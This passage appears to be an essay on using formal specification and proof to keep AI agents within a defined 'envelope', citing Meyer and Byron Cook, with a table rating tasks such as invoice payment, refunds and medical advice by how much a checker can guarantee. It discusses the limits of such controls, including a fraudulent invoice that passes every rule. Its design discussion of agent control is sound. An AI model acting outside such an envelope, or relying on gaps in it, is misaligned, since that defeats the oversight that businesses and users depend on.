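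Even if proofs took no effort, they wouldn't supply a missing requirement. *AI for software engineering* (Meyer, 2025) identifies two obstacles to programming with AI, hallucination and the difficulty of specifying goals, and proposes combining AI with formal specification and proof. This is a good answer to hallucination, because a checker can reject a program that looks right but isn't. It only partly solves the difficulty of specifying goals. Formal language makes a vague goal easier to notice, but someone still has to decide what the goal is.

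In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (2026), Cook proposes that people specify an "envelope" within which agents may act, and that software keep the agents inside it. He lists three main difficulties: translating rules into logic correctly, getting people to agree on what the rules mean, and the computing effort that some proofs need. He told Software Engineering Daily that the alternative is for people to read the output of perhaps a thousand agents, and that they would certainly miss things.

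AWS sells tools for this purpose, so Cook has a commercial interest in the approach, but his claim is fairly modest. An envelope limits what an agent can do, though the agent can still make poor choices inside it.

### Which tasks suit a partial guarantee?

Cook separates questions with right or wrong answers, such as whether a two-family building needs sprinklers, from questions such as "is this a good poem?" This is a useful start, but a question can have a right answer that no checker can find, as when a hotel above a nightclub is noisy but no database records it.

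A partial guarantee covers most possible failures if people agree on what counts as a failure, the checker has the records it needs to detect one, and the agent can't cause one without going through the checker. The table applies these conditions to some common tasks.

| Task | How much a partial guarantee covers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paying invoices from approved suppliers | Most | Wrong amounts, wrong accounts and double payments show up in the payment request and the company's records |
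| Refunding cancelled orders | Most | The company sets the conditions, and the order record usually contains the relevant facts |
| Changing who can open a company's files | Most | Access is a yes-or-no matter that the computer system itself controls |
| Deleting files that the user has named | Most | A frame condition can protect all the other files |
| Booking a trip | Some | Prices and dates are on record, but comfort and safety are only partly so |
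| Writing a press release | Little | A checker can compare names and dates with a record, but readers decide whether the text is tactful or convincing |
| Recommending a restaurant | Little | The result depends mainly on taste, and the agent may never make a tool call |
| Advising a patient about symptoms | Little | Many of the important facts are in no record, and bad advice can do harm without any tool call |

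Even in the first four rows, the remaining failures may be the most expensive. If a criminal takes over an approved supplier's email account and sends a plausible invoice, the payment may satisfy every rule. A company might therefore let its agent pay small invoices automatically and have an employee call the supplier about large ones.

A mixed task such as booking a trip can be divided between the checker and the traveler.

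Medical advice is harder to divide because so much depends on the part nobody can formalize. Cook contrasts poetry, where people don't need to trust the AI, with banking, where trust is crucial. Medicine often has high stakes too, but without banking's precise records. A proof that a medical assistant never shares a patient's records is well worth having, but it gives the patient no reason to trust the diagnosis.
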